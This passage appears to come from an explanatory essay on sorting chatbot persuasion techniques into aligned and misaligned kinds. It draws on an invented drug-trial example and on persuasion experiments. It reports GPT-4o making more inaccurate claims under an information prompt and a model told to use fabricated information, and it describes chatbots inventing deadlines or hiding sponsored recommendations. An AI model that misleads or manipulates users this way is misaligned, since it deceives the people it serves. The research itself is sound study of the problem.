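An invented pair of sentences shows what the sorting can and cannot do. Suppose that a trial gave a drug to 10,000 adults and a placebo to another 10,000. There were 140 heart attacks in the first group and 200 in the second, a reduction of 30 per cent. A chatbot then recommends the drug in one of two ways:

| Chatbot sentence | Labels from the text alone | Labels with the trial report at hand |
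|---|---|---|
| In a trial of 20,000 adults, the drug cut heart attacks by 30 per cent. | Evidence-based persuasion (aligned) | Evidence-based persuasion (aligned) |
| In a trial of 20,000 adults, the drug cut heart attacks by 60 per cent. | Evidence-based persuasion (aligned) | Evidence-based persuasion (aligned) and misrepresentation (distortive) |

A reader can tell the two sentences apart only by checking them against the trial report, and the label "evidence-based persuasion" does not help with that check. If there had been no trial, the added label would be false information.

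A patient weighing the side effects might still reasonably feel misled by the true sentence. The drug prevented six heart attacks for every 1,000 people who took it, which sounds much less impressive than 30 per cent. Choosing the larger-sounding figure is framing, another aligned technique.

Evidence was the most effective strategy in the 2025 experiments, but pushing models towards it with the information prompt made them less accurate. With that prompt, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. The information prompt therefore raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to about ten. A catalogue that sorts techniques by type would show only that the model had moved towards an acceptable technique.

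The chatbots' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded no better than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a mild test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But participants seem to have been poor at noticing falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

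### Judging the technique or its use

Judging techniques by type is practical because an annotator can often do it from the text, before its audience has read it. The same rules apply to every topic, and a developer can build them into training, as Wei and colleagues did. The moral argument for this approach is that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm, as opposed to outcome harm, which occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

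This argument works best for threats and impersonation, which are rarely acceptable from a chatbot. It works less well for much of the rest of the list. Wei and colleagues class time pressure as aligned, although a chatbot can invent a deadline. They also class priming as aligned, but define it as a subtle and often unconscious influence, which is hard to reconcile with respect for a person's reasoning. They class discouragement as misaligned because it lowers someone's confidence in order to influence them, but a chatbot can help an overconfident beginner by talking them out of a dangerous climb.

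The alternative is to judge each use of a technique by its truth, its context and the person's consent. "You have until Friday to apply" is helpful if the deadline is real and manipulative if it isn't. A frightening description of a fire is appropriate when the building is burning. Consent can change the judgement even when the words stay the same. A student who asks a chatbot to criticise her essay as harshly as possible has agreed to some discouragement, while someone who asks for comfort has not.

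A hidden purpose can also make an otherwise acceptable technique objectionable, and a technique label would not reveal that purpose. Akbulut and colleagues hold that rational persuasion requires transparent goals as well as sound evidence. By that standard, a chatbot that accurately praises a book because a sponsor paid for the recommendation is not using rational persuasion unless it discloses the payment.

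Judging a technique by its use requires information that the text doesn't contain, and annotators may excuse a technique because they like the cause. Outcomes are even harder to establish. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and researchers cannot ethically inflict such harm in an experiment.

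A sensible compromise is to judge the clearest cases, such as threats, by technique type alone, and to record truth, context and consent separately for the others. Truth is the easiest of these to check at scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a subset its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. To judge consent, a developer would need to know what the user had asked for and what the operator had told the chatbot to do, and so would have to store the labels with the whole conversation and the chatbot's instructions.
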